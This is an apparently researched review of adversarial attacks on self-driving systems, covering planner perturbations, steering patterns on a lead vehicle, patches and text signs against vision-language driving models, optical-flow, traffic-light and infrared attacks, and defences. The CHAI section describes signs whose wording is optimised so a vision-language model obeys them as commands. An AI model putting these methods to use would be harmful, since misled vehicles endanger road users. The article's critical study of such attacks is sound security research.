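*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) attacks planners that choose from a fixed list of candidate trajectories. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, and three versions of GTRS have between 4,096 and 16,384. Each planner converts its camera images into a top-down map of features. Its scoring head then uses that map to score every candidate, and the planner returns the highest-scoring one. In the versions tested, no separate program checks whether the chosen path runs through an obstacle.

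Suppose a planner scores the safe path 4.1 and a path that hits the car in front 3.9. The attack, DERAIL, only has to close a gap of 0.2. Bouzidi and colleagues state as a theorem that any change in the features larger than *m*/2*L* is enough to switch the choice, where *m* is the gap and *L* is the limit on how fast a score can change with the features. Their proof only shows that a smaller change can't switch it. A larger one may or may not, depending on its direction. The argument that these planners are fragile therefore rests on the experiments.

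Like a plain "box" or "no box" result, the winning choice gives the search no gradient to follow. DERAIL therefore replaces it with an average of all the candidates, weighted toward those with higher scores. The loss has three terms. One rewards driving far ahead without swerving, one rewards moving sideways, and the braking term rewards slow, jerky progress. These goals partly conflict, and removing the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners, by up to 8 percentage points.

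The first attack changed the front camera's image data by at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, using a new perturbation for each scene. The planned path led to a collision in 26 to 51 percent of scenes, depending on the planner, compared with 1 to 11 percent without the attack. An older method with the same pixel limit, which raises the planner's training loss, reached 8 to 31 percent, so aiming for dangerous driving evidently works better than aiming only for bad output.

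For a patch that an attacker might put on a vehicle, the results are much weaker. The team pasted patches onto the nearest vehicle in recorded scenes, and pasted on random textures as a control. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision, in percent, for one driving log (a continuous recording) and for all the logs they used, which were half of the 136 in the test set:

| Planner | One log: no patch | One log: random | One log: DERAIL | All logs: no patch | All logs: random | All logs: DERAIL |
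| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

On the single log, the patch raised the collision rate of GTRS-Dense by 25 percentage points. Over all logs, the increase was about 2 points for GTRS-Dense and little more than 1 for GTRS-DP. DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug remained clearly vulnerable, with increases of about 12 and 7 points. The figures for the single log are all multiples of one twelfth, so it probably contained just 12 usable scenes. The 25-point increase for GTRS-Dense would then mean four collisions instead of one.

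The random texture caused no systematic harm and made almost no difference over all logs. On the single log, it raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7 to 25 percent, which is one extra collision in 12 scenes, although according to the paper's text the rates of all four planners were unchanged.

The success rates are less informative, because an attack counts as successful if it lowers the planner's overall driving score by any amount. DERAIL's patch has a success rate of 100 percent on the single log, but the rate apparently counts whole logs, so a test on one log can only give 0 or 100 percent. The random texture also got 100 percent against two of the planners. Over all logs, the random texture succeeded in 42 to 55 percent of cases, about what one would expect from a change with no systematic effect, and DERAIL succeeded in 51 to 69 percent.

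Even the rates over all logs come from tests that favoured the attacker, because the program optimised each patch on the same log that it was tested on, and the team excluded scenes without a suitable vehicle 5 to 10 metres away. Each test also covers only a single plan, made from the images at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the wrong choice would persist as the car moves. In a further test with altered image data, perturbations computed on one GTRS version slightly disturbed the others, but perturbations transferred almost not at all between DiffusionDrive and GTRS.

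Bouzidi and colleagues also tried simply making the planner's internal features as different as possible from normal, but this hardly affected DiffusionDrive. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AFM, an attack with a similar goal against models that contain a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. AFM uses flow matching, which generates images by moving random noise step by step towards a realistic picture. It traces the camera image back to noise, slightly alters both the noise and the direction of movement, and generates a nearly identical picture that disturbs the features of the road area. AFM can generate the picture in one step, but it still has to repeat the search for the right alterations many times.

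Zeng and colleagues call AFM a grey-box attack because it needs the gradients of the Transformer part but not the rest of the model. They also report that the images work against other models with Transformers, so an attacker would not need the target's gradients. But AFM changes image data, so the attacker would still have to replace the images between the camera and the network.

### JackZebra: steering from the vehicle ahead

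The patterned T-shirts worn by pedestrians in CARLA had little effect on SimLingo, a vision-language driving agent, because the pattern was too small and left the picture too soon. A pattern on a vehicle driving just ahead can be larger and stay in view longer. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's vehicle has a screen on its rear that shows a series of patterns to steer the car behind it onto a different route. The attack, called JackZebra, is meant to bring the victim's car to a place the attacker has chosen while the car appears to drive normally.

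Beforehand, a program computes one pattern for each of five steering directions, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. It uses a search with two opposing sides:

min over *δ*, max over *δ*_b and *δ*_s: *L*(*y**, *f*(*V* with *δ*, *δ*_b; *S* + *δ*_s))

Here *V* is the camera image, *S* stands for other inputs such as navigation signals, *f* is the driving model and *y** is the output the attacker wants. The program adjusts the pattern *δ* to lower the loss. At intervals it adjusts the background (*δ*_b) and the signals (*δ*_s), within limits, to raise the loss. This method therefore optimises the pattern for the worst conditions the program can find, rather than for average conditions as expectation over transformation does.

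On the road, the attacker's software films the victim, estimates how far it has strayed from the chosen route and displays the pattern whose steering effect best matches the correction needed. If the victim starts to follow its navigation left, the screen switches to a pattern meant to steer it right. The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after only about three quarters of the switches, compared with the half expected by chance, but this feedback meant that the next pattern could make up for a miss.

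Sun and colleagues tested 39 diverted routes in CARLA with SimLingo and with TCP, a smaller model without language. Each model reached the attacker's destination on 34 routes. Control became harder to maintain on longer routes. Across both models, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one junction, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. In a test of 14 weather and lighting conditions on one route, the victim completed the diversion in 11. It failed in heavy rain, which blurred the pattern, and when low sun reflected off the vehicle ahead. The victim also failed to make a full second stop at two of five stop signs.

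These numbers are impressive for a simulation, but the team doesn't report an important control, simulated drives behind a vehicle with a blank screen or an ordinary advertisement. Driving models learn from traffic, where following the vehicle ahead is often sensible, so the vehicle itself may account for part of the effect. The team also assumes, rather optimistically, that an attacker who knows the car's make and model can obtain the victim's weights or those of a similar model. When the team tried patterns on versions of TCP they weren't computed for, the victims still covered 79 to 100 percent of four diverted routes, but those versions were closely related to the original.

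The physical test was much more modest. A small model car followed another one indoors. The lead car carried a phone as its rear screen, and a server ran TCP and sent steering commands to the following car. The instruction was always to go straight, while the phone showed a preset sequence of patterns. In one room, the following car steered on average 20.5 degrees to the left during the "left" pattern and 13.1 degrees to the right during the "right" pattern, compared with 1.4 degrees to the right without a pattern. In the other room, it steered 10 degrees to the right during the "right" pattern.

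The physical test showed that displayed patterns can steer a real camera-driven vehicle, at least a very small one. But the victim had no original route to leave and no destination, and the patterns didn't respond to what it did. The claim in the paper's abstract is broader: that simulated and real-world tests both show victims leaving their routes and stopping where the attacker wants.

### When the model answers in sentences

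In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put computed patches on advertising surfaces in CARLA and tested three vision-language driving models: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scenario, the car approached a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating on the grounds that the road was clear. In the other, the car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the patch was meant to make the model recommend turning right.

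The three models phrase their answers differently, so the team used a separate network to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. The loss is

*L* = 1 − cos(*e*_answer, *e*_target)

where the cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way. The program had no access to weights. It tried random changes to the patch in both directions, as in the black-box methods above, and used about 6,000 trial patches for each search. The program also averaged each trial over five slightly altered views, which would bring the number of queries to about 30,000.

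With a patch in view, the models recommended the intended dangerous action in 73.5 to 76 percent of frames, compared with 4 to 6 percent without one. The share of descriptions that mentioned the pedestrian fell from 92 to 21 percent for Dolphins and from 95 to 48 percent for LeapVAD. Fernandez and colleagues counted mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian", so a sentence saying there are no pedestrians would count as a detection.

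LeapVAD's results also show that detecting a person doesn't ensure a safe decision. The model recommended the dangerous action, driving on, in 68.4 percent of frames at the crossing and mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2 percent. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least 16.6 percent of them.

One reason for caution is that the team compared the patches with an unpatched scene rather than an ordinary poster or a random texture. They also measured the advice but don't report how often the simulated car hit anything. The frame counts are puzzling too. The paper reports that LeapVAD's longest unbroken run of wrong answers averaged 7.8 frames, but at 85 km/h a car covers the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible in about 3.4 seconds, which gives only 7 frames at the stated interval of half a second.

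In a separate study of transfer, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, computed one patch for each model and tried it on the other two, with only five trials for each pairing and scenario. These are the success rates at the crossing, in percent of frames:

| Patch computed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
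| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The motorway results are similar. The team calculates a transfer rate by dividing each patch's success rate on another model by its success rate on the model it was made for, and reports that patches keep 73 to 91 percent of their effect at the crossing. The paper concludes that OmniDrive's different image network gives it some protection, but this conclusion depends on an arithmetic error. LeapVAD's patch succeeded in 72.1 percent of frames on OmniDrive and 71.7 percent on LeapVAD, which is a transfer rate of 1.01, not the 0.85 given in the paper. With the correct figure, patches from other models keep an average of 89 percent of their effect on OmniDrive, more than on either of the other two models, so OmniDrive looks like the least protected of the three.

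The two studies also report different results for OmniDrive. At the crossing, the patch made for that model succeeded in 84.4 percent of frames in the transfer study and 71.8 percent in the comparison, even though the scenario and search settings appear to be the same. That gap is as large as many of the differences between models that the team attributes to architecture.

These patches transferred well while DERAIL's perturbations barely did, perhaps because the patches depend less on fine detail. DERAIL changed each pixel slightly and relied on the exact weights of one network. The patches on the advertising surfaces could change their pixels by any amount, and the search for them used only the models' answers. Any large, garish image in the scene might also cause part of the effect. Testing a random patch would show how much, as it did for DERAIL.

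### CHAI: a sign that gives orders

A model that can read is much simpler to attack, because the attacker can write down what it should do. CHAI, short for Command Hijacking against Embodied AI, is the attack behind The Decoder's report on signs with readable text. Burbano and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with JackZebra's, developed it for cars, drones and robots that use a vision-language model to make decisions. A program first searches for wording that the model is likely to obey, with another language model suggesting candidates. The program then optimises the sign's appearance, including its colours and font.

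The team tested CHAI with OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. In the driving test, which used recorded street scenes, the success rate reached 81.8 percent. When a drone had to find and follow a particular vehicle, a sign on another vehicle misled it in up to 95.5 percent of trials. When it had to choose a safe place for an emergency landing, the success rate was up to 68.1 percent. The drone figures do not apply to cars, and the driving figure measures the model's decisions about pictures rather than the motion of a car in traffic.

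A CHAI sign meets the definition of an adversarial pattern, because a program chose its wording, colours and font to make the model mistake text in the scene for an instruction. A human driver who saw a home-made placard with the words "Turn left" would read them correctly but would hardly take them as an order. The wallpaper-like textures for stereo cameras also meet the definition. The fake 80 sign doesn't, because it would deceive a person too.

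The same words in plain black type would not meet the definition, even if they worked. How much the computed design adds also matters in practice. If most of the effect comes from the meaning of the words, the attacker hardly needs a computer, and the sign should withstand poor printing, odd angles and a change of model far better than a patch that relies on exact pixel values, because it only has to remain legible. But the sign has no effect on a system that doesn't use text to make decisions.

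### How close these models are to cars on the road

None of these studies tested the driving system of a car on sale or a robotaxi in service. Fernandez and colleagues chose their three models because the code was public and the models used only cameras, which made them comparable but excluded systems with lidar. LeapVAD relies partly on GPT-4, which it reaches over the internet. The models that JackZebra attacks drive mainly by a single forward camera, and DERAIL's planners use three cameras. Waymo's robotaxi has far more cameras, as well as lidar and radar.

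Bouzidi and colleagues argue that planners of the kind they attacked are already in commercial use, and name Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos. But the works they cite are about predicting how other road users will move and generating artificial training scenes. Neither shows that a vehicle on the road chooses its path with a scoring head and no further check. A manufacturer may well have added a conventional program that rejects any path through a known obstacle. Such a check would stop many of DERAIL's collisions if it gets the obstacle's position from a source the pattern hasn't also misled.

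Research models most closely resemble commercial ones in camera-only end-to-end driving, and the two may share real weaknesses there. The size of the risk is unclear, however. The test of printed patches on four commercially available cars covered sign recognition, so it does not show how an end-to-end planner in a production car would respond.

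## German studies and how the technical press reported them

Researchers in Germany have tested adversarial patterns on several parts of a car's perception system. In one of the earliest studies, from 2019, a group in Tübingen attacked software that measures motion. By 2025, a team in Karlsruhe was testing printed patches on a self-driving research car.

### The colour patch from Tübingen

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next. If the corner of a parked van is in column 400 of one frame and in column 406 of the next, on the same row, its flow is (6, 0). To calculate the flow, software looks for the place in the second frame that matches a given point in the first:

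*I*(*x*, *y*, *t*) ≈ *I*(*x* + *u*, *y* + *v*, *t* + 1)

Here *I* is the brightness at a point, *t* is the frame number and (*u*, *v*) is the flow. The task resembles stereo matching, but both images come from one camera at different moments, and the software must search in two dimensions instead of along a row. When a car drives, the whole scene appears to move, with nearby objects crossing the picture faster than distant ones. Software can therefore use the flow to estimate distances and to detect anything that moves on its own, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

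Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, tested five networks that estimate optical flow and two older methods that contain no neural network. Their program pasted a round patch at the same place in both frames and adjusted its pixels to minimise

*L* = (*f* · *f̃*) / (|*f*| |*f̃*|)

where *f* is the flow the network predicts without the patch and *f̃* the flow it predicts with it. This is the cosine of the angle between the two, which falls to −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the program was trying to reverse the motion the network reported. Because the network's own prediction served as the reference, the team didn't need correct answers for the search. They could use about 32,000 frames from the KITTI street recordings instead of the 200 for which KITTI provides the true flow.

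They used those 200 to measure the damage. The table shows the endpoint error, which is the average distance in pixels between the predicted flow and the true one:

| Network | No patch | Patch of 0.1% of the image | Patch of 0.5% | Patch of 4.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.00 |
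| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.43 |

In FlowNetC and FlowNet2, a patch covering about half a percent of the picture could disturb the estimated flow in half of it. The errors of the other three networks rose by at most 13 percent. SpyNet was among the least affected, but it had the largest error of the five even without the patch.

These were white-box attacks, with a separate patch for each network. Ranjan and colleagues also computed a single patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tested it on the other methods. It raised FlowNetC's error from 14.56 to 86.12 pixels but had practically no effect on SpyNet, Back2Future or the two older methods. The team calls this a black-box attack, but FlowNetC is one of the smaller networks that make up FlowNet2, so the patch had in effect already been computed on the only network it transferred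 to.

Finally, they printed this patch, placed it in a real scene and filmed it. It disturbed FlowNetC whether or not the camera moved, and the disturbance vanished when a person stood in front of the patch. FlowNet2 was easier to disturb when the camera moved. The team shows these results on video but gives no error figures for them, so all the measured errors come from patches pasted into recorded images.

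In *Researchers send wake-up call to the car industry*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Ranjan estimates that creating the pattern takes three or perhaps four hours. The team had informed the major manufacturers of self-driving technology several months earlier. The release describes the risk to cars already on the road as extremely low, and co-author Michael Black adds that optical flow "may be a component of existing systems". The researchers couldn't know whether it was, because manufacturers don't publish how their software works.

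### Freiburg finds the cause

Ranjan and colleagues suspected that FlowNetC and FlowNet2 were vulnerable because of their encoder-decoder design. Such a network shrinks the image step by step into a compact summary, then expands that into a motion estimate for every pixel. The three networks that resisted the patch instead use a spatial pyramid, estimating motion on a coarse version of the image and then correcting it on finer ones.

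In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) disproved this with a counterexample. FlowNetS is a plain encoder-decoder network, yet patches hardly affect it. It lacks FlowNetC's correlation layer, which scores how well features from the first frame match features from the second.

The three Freiburg researchers, who presented their paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022, then tested the correlation layer. They ran FlowNetC on the same scenes with an adversarial patch and with a patch of random noise in the same place, and copied intermediate results from the noise run into the attacked run. Without copying, the average error was 25.95 pixels. It fell to 12.67, close to the normal level, when they copied the output of the correlation layer, but stayed high, at 28.36, when they copied the output of a branch that bypasses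 this layer.

The layer fails because of what researchers call the aperture problem. Someone who watches a striped surface through a small hole can't tell how far it has moved, because the stripes all look alike. In FlowNetC, each feature the layer compares is based on a window of only 31 by 31 pixels. If the window lies entirely inside a repetitive patch, it matches many places equally well, and the later layers spread the resulting errors across the picture. The windows are 106 pixels wide in RAFT, a newer network, and 631 in PWC-Net, so they usually include some of the patch's surroundings.

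If this explanation is right, an attacker shouldn't need to compute anything. Schrodi and colleagues drew a striped disc by hand and compared it with optimised patches of the same size, about 2 percent of the image. They tried each patch at many positions and recorded the error at the worst one:

| Network | No patch | Optimised patch | Hand-drawn stripes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 |
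| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 9.95 | 12.54 | 13.08 |

The stripes harmed FlowNetC nearly as much as the optimised patch did. Even at a typical position rather than the worst one, they doubled its error to 23.41 pixels, while the error of every other network except FlowNet2 stayed roughly the same.

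The last row of the table shows the repaired FlowNetC. The team added layers before the comparison, which widened the network's window from 31 to 103 pixels, and trained it with the more modern procedure used for RAFT. The repaired network was about as resistant as PWC-Net and RAFT, and more accurate than the original when no patch was present. Because the team changed both the window and the training, the table alone doesn't show that the wider window made the network more resistant. But the team also built versions with windows of intermediate size, and the damage generally shrank as the window grew.

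They also made the opposite change, giving RAFT the front part of FlowNetC and removing a second branch that processes context. RAFT's worst-case error with the striped disc rose from 8.69 to 19.12 pixels, although its normal error hardly changed. Researchers in this field can rarely remove a weakness from one network and create it in another, which makes the Freiburg explanation convincing.

Schrodi and colleagues also found a mistake in the Tübingen experiment. A network needs pixel values on the scale used in its training, but Ranjan's team had given FlowNetC and FlowNet2 values on a different scale. With the largest patch at the worst position, correcting this lowered FlowNetC's error from 197 to 52 pixels, still more than four times its normal level. FlowNet2's error fell from 43.14 to 13.36 pixels, compared with 10.07 without a patch. The Tübingen result therefore holds for FlowNetC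 but is much weaker for FlowNet2. FlowNet2 can still be misled, since the hand-drawn stripes more than doubled its error at the worst position.

The Freiburg team also studied faint perturbations of the whole image. With access to the network's weights and the input images, they could make a flow network output any motion they chose, including a field of arrows in the shape of the number 42. A single faint perturbation computed in advance for all images had little effect. They conclude that well-designed flow networks are safe from such perturbations unless the attacker has access to the camera's image stream. This is plausible for the networks and the one search method they tried, but a better search might still find a perturbation that works.

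### A red light that the software registers as green

Later German work dealt mainly with traffic signs and traffic lights. The earlier steps included a collection of traffic-sign stickers, a test by the IT security research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, and a thesis co-supervised at Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI.

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, attacked traffic-light detectors. An attacker can't easily cover a traffic light with stickers, and its appearance changes as it switches. The team therefore placed the patch below the light, like a poster on the pole. They decided against hiding the light, because a car with a stored map knows that there should be one. Instead, they tried to make the detector find the light in the right place and report red as green. The loss has four terms:

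*L* = *α* · *L*_cls + *β* · *L*_bbox + *γ* · *L*_tv + *δ* · *L*_green

*L*_cls pushes the label towards green, *L*_bbox keeps the box in its true position and *L*_tv favours smooth colour changes. *L*_green penalises green areas in the patch itself. Without this term, the detector might report a second, imaginary green light on the poster, which the rest of the software could reject as implausible.

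Pavlitska and colleagues first tested their patches digitally, using the detectors YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 and four collections of street photographs. They report that the attacks were strong throughout but give no overall success rate. The collection with only four kinds of traffic-light label was the easiest to attack, and YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. When a detector also had to recognise arrows, a patch meant to turn a red arrow green sometimes changed the labels of other green arrows as well.

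The team then printed patches and put them under a mobile traffic light of the kind used at roadworks. They judged success by looking at the detector's output for photographs taken from 2 to 10 metres away. The smallest of three patches stopped suppressing the red light as the distance grew, while the two larger ones kept working. A patch computed with *L*_bbox worked as intended in digital form, but in print it only hid the red light and didn't produce a green one.

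For the last test, they used CoCar NextGen, a research car based on an Audi Q5, which drove autonomously in a closed test area in Karlsruhe. Its software, ATLAS, combines detections from several cameras with a detailed map and earlier frames, and then decides which lights apply to the car.

This made the attack much harder. ATLAS discarded detections of nonexistent lights, and when a patch hid a light, it set the light's state to "unknown". At a junction with several lights for the same lane, a patch under one of them had no effect, because the correct detection of another light overrode it. With a single light, the patch only slightly lowered the software's confidence under a clear sky, but under cloud it sometimes changed the label from red to green.

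When that happened, the car drove on towards the red light without slowing down. As it came closer, ATLAS sometimes recovered the correct colour and lost it again, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Within 2 metres of the light, ATLAS always recognised red, but too late, and the car stopped beyond the stop line. Even if the brakes act instantly and slow the car at 8 m/s², it can stop within 2 metres only if it is travelling at about 20 km/h or less.

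This result is notable because few studies have used a printed patch to make a real automated vehicle drive dangerously. It is hard to say how often this would happen, because Pavlitska and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how many failed. They describe the changes from red to green as inconsistent in one passage and as reliable at medium distances in another. They also state that the car was between 1 and 7 metres from the light during the tests and that the software began to recover below 7 metres, so it is unclear which distances they mean by medium.

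The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The team had the detector's weights and computed the patches using photographs of three traffic lights at the test site. The most effective patch was 80 centimetres wide, and the team considers anything larger unrealistic. They say the attack would probably fail at an ordinary junction with several lights.

### Infrared light through a printed film

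A patch 80 centimetres wide is hard to overlook. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, describes an attack that instead uses light people can't see. They presented their work in February 2026 at NDSS, a conference on network and system security. An infrared lamp shines on a traffic sign through a transparent film with a pattern printed on it. Many camera sensors respond to infrared light, so the camera records a sign partly discoloured in that pattern, while a person sees only the normal sign.

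To search for a pattern, the program has to predict how the sign will look to the camera. The team photographed signs with and without the lamp and derived a simple formula for each colour channel *c*:

IR_c = VIS_c + *ρ*_c · VIS_red

VIS is the sign in ordinary light, and IR is the same sign with the lamp on. The factor *ρ* is largest for red and shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, because the lamp's power is fixed. Where the film blocks the lamp's light, the sign keeps its normal colours.

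The program doesn't need the network's weights, only its scores. It places a number of small squares at random on the sign and moves some of them at each step, keeping the change if the score for the wanted error improves. The number of squares it moves at step *i* is

*k*(*i*) = ⌈(*k* / 2) · exp(*i* · ln(2 / *k*) / *Q*)⌉

where *k* is the total number of squares and *Q* the maximum number of queries. With 192 squares, the program moves 96 at first and only one at the end, so it starts with large changes and finishes with fine corrections. In most of the digital tests it needed a few hundred queries at most, far fewer than the half million that measuring the slope for every pixel of a patch can take.

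Because the lamp competes with daylight, the success rate depends strongly on brightness. These are the digital results for a network that classifies German traffic signs, in percent:

| Light on the sign (lux) | Any speed limit to the lowest | Stop sign to a speed limit | Any wrong sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 96.1 | 76.4 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 94.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.5 | 69.2 | 93.6 |
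| 3,000 | 81.4 | 57.2 | 89.0 |
| 4,000 | 41.1 | 15.1 | 67.9 |
| 5,000 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 28.6 |

At 5,000 lux, the attack had almost no chance of getting a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign. Outdoor light at midday is often well above 10,000 lux. Zimmer and colleagues describe their attack as robust in bright conditions, but they ran their physical tests at about 1,000 lux, in a lit basement and in a car park. That light level is closer to dusk or a very dark day than to normal daylight.

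Under those conditions the attack worked very well. The team made ten patterns for each of five goals. For every goal, all ten worked indoors and between eight and ten worked outdoors. With only ten patterns per goal, even a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate of about 75 percent. The team also mounted a camera at the rear-view mirror of a car and drove past the sign from 30 metres away. At 30 km/h, the intended error occurred in 84 to 98 percent of frames, depending on the goal. At these rates, tracking over several frames would probably not have corrected the error. The car had a human driver and didn't react to the signs, so the experiment doesn't show what an automated vehicle would have done.

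The threat to cars on the road depends mainly on whether their cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light. Zimmer and colleagues used cameras without one. They argue that many manufacturers leave the filter out because it makes the camera worse at night, and they name the Tesla Model 3 as an example. Khan and colleagues, in their review of attacks on perception systems, list such filters among the obstacles to infrared attacks. Both groups can be right, because some cars may have the filter and others may not. Measuring the camera of a production vehicle would have settled the question for at least one model, but nobody in the Bochum study did so. The team informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chip maker OnSemi of its findings, which doesn't mean that their products are affected.

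Another weak point is that the attacker needs the scores of the network in the car to search for a pattern. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get them through a diagnostic interface. The attacker could also compute the pattern on a different network. In the digital tests, patterns made this way that only had to cause some wrong label worked in 56 to 77 percent of cases, compared with more than 95 percent on the network they were made for. The team doesn't report how well patterns transfer when they have to cause one particular wrong label, which is normally harder.

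In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) also used infrared light to attack traffic-sign classification. They point out that most physical attacks involve attaching something, which infrared light makes unnecessary.

### Why the Munich foil is different

Another project from Munich places a foil on the sensor. The researchers presented it at VehicleSec 2026, a vehicle security conference, as *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. The foil affects cameras and lidar and, as the title indicates, shifts the sensor's perspective.

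Unlike an adversarial pattern, a foil that shifts the view makes the recording itself wrong, so even a perfectly trained network would report a pedestrian in the wrong place. If the view shifted by a hypothetical 2 degrees, a pedestrian 30 metres away would appear about a metre to one side of her true position. At a kerb, that error can determine whether the software places her on the pavement or in the lane.

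Such a foil works through optics, so it isn't a computed pixel pattern and doesn't require a search for a texture that makes a particular network err. An attacker therefore needs no weights, scores or substitute network, and transfer between networks isn't an obstacle. The same principle can work on lidar, which also depends on light travelling in a straight line. However, someone has to get to the car to attach the foil, which isn't necessary with a poster beside a road.

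The scratched lens covers of He and colleagues look similar, but a program computed those scratches to mislead a network, so they count as adversarial patterns. The difference also matters for protection, because training a network on adversarial images may help against the scratches but can't enable the network to detect that a clean, plausible picture comes from the wrong angle. Comparing the picture with data from another sensor might reveal the error, provided that a foil doesn't cover that sensor too.

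### From the paper to the article

A reader who meets one of these studies in the news needs to know whether the attack was digital or physical, whether the researchers tested a network or a car, what access the attacker needed, and what the most prominent number measures. For the Tübingen patch, readers can compare the research paper with two texts from the researchers' own institute, the press release and a popular account by Black in *Attack on autopilots*.

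| Question | Press release | Black's account | Research paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital or physical? | Printed pattern placed in the scene | Pattern in the scene or in the image data | Errors measured with pasted patches; printed patch shown on video |
| Network or car? | Networks that future cars may contain | Networks that future cars may contain | Five networks and two older methods |
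| Access needed? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Weights of the network or of a close relative |
| First number | Three to four hours of work | Five patches | Less than 1 percent of the image |

Both popular texts deal well with the public's main question, whether cars on the road are in danger. They describe the danger as low and present flow networks as a likely part of future cars, not as a proven part of present ones. The text below the headlines also makes clear that nobody had caused a car to crash.

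The press release and Black's account are less reliable on how widespread the weakness is. The release doesn't mention that three of the five networks and the older methods resisted the patch. Black writes that it was very easy to disturb all five networks, but his own paper contradicts this unless an increase of a few percent in the error counts as a disturbance. He may have been thinking of another test, in which the team gave the networks two identical images. The correct flow is then zero everywhere, but the networks they examined showed irregularities in their internal layers even without a patch, which is a defect but not a failure under attack.

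The first number in the release, three to four hours, is correct and easy to remember. It is how long a team of specialists needed when they already had the networks' weights. It doesn't show how often the patch works or how long an attacker without the weights would need.

Later work by the Freiburg researchers made Black's remark that a disruptive pattern might appear in the scene by accident more plausible. The remark seemed odd because such a pattern takes hours to compute, but the researchers showed that simple stripes, which are common in any city, can be enough to disrupt FlowNetC.

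The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems described the networks in English as vulnerable to "adversarial attacks", but its German notice, *Farbfleck könnte autonom fahrende Fahrzeuge verwirren* (2019), uses "Hackerangriffe", or hacker attacks. This changes the meaning slightly, because a German reader would probably picture someone breaking into the car's computer, but a printed patch doesn't require that. The choice is understandable because German has no established word for "adversarial" in this sense, and the notice explains in the next sentence that a simple colour pattern might be enough. TUM's press release about its own research, *Protecting autonomous vehicles against cyberattacks* (2026), uses a similar word, and its summary makes clear that the attacks target cameras and other sensors.

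*Study*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, explains more clearly what access an attacker needs. It covers thermal cameras, which record heat radiation, and says that an attacker can manipulate their data without physical access to the system because the weakness lies in the sensor and its image processing. It quotes Sara Rampazzi of the University of Florida, who says her team evaluated the software inside the cameras. This suggests that the researchers tested a component, and that the manipulated data would then reach the car or drone. The article adds that the team developed methods to detect and suppress suspicious signals.

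PCtipp, a Swiss computer magazine, repeated NC State's claim that RisingAttacK, which forces a whole ranking of wrong answers, works against all of the most widely used computer vision systems. The claim went well beyond the experiments, in which the researchers changed image files to attack four networks that label whole photographs, and had access to the networks' weights.

The exaggeration in that case began at the university, and a journalist who trusted the release would have repeated it in good faith. To notice it, PCtipp's writer would have had to check in the paper which networks the team had tested. A few articles and press releases can't show how often German-language journalists repeat such exaggerations, or whether they do so more often than journalists elsewhere.

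## Defences and what each can guarantee

Most defences are empirical, meaning that they have been tested only against known patterns. A detector that withstands a thousand known adversarial patches may still fail against a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the result. For example, the proof may apply to any single patch that covers up to 2 percent of the picture, including patches that nobody has invented yet, but not to a larger one.

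### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial patterns to the training images and keeps the correct labels, so that the network learns to give the right answer anyway. It consists of two nested searches:

min over *θ*: E[max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*: *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)]

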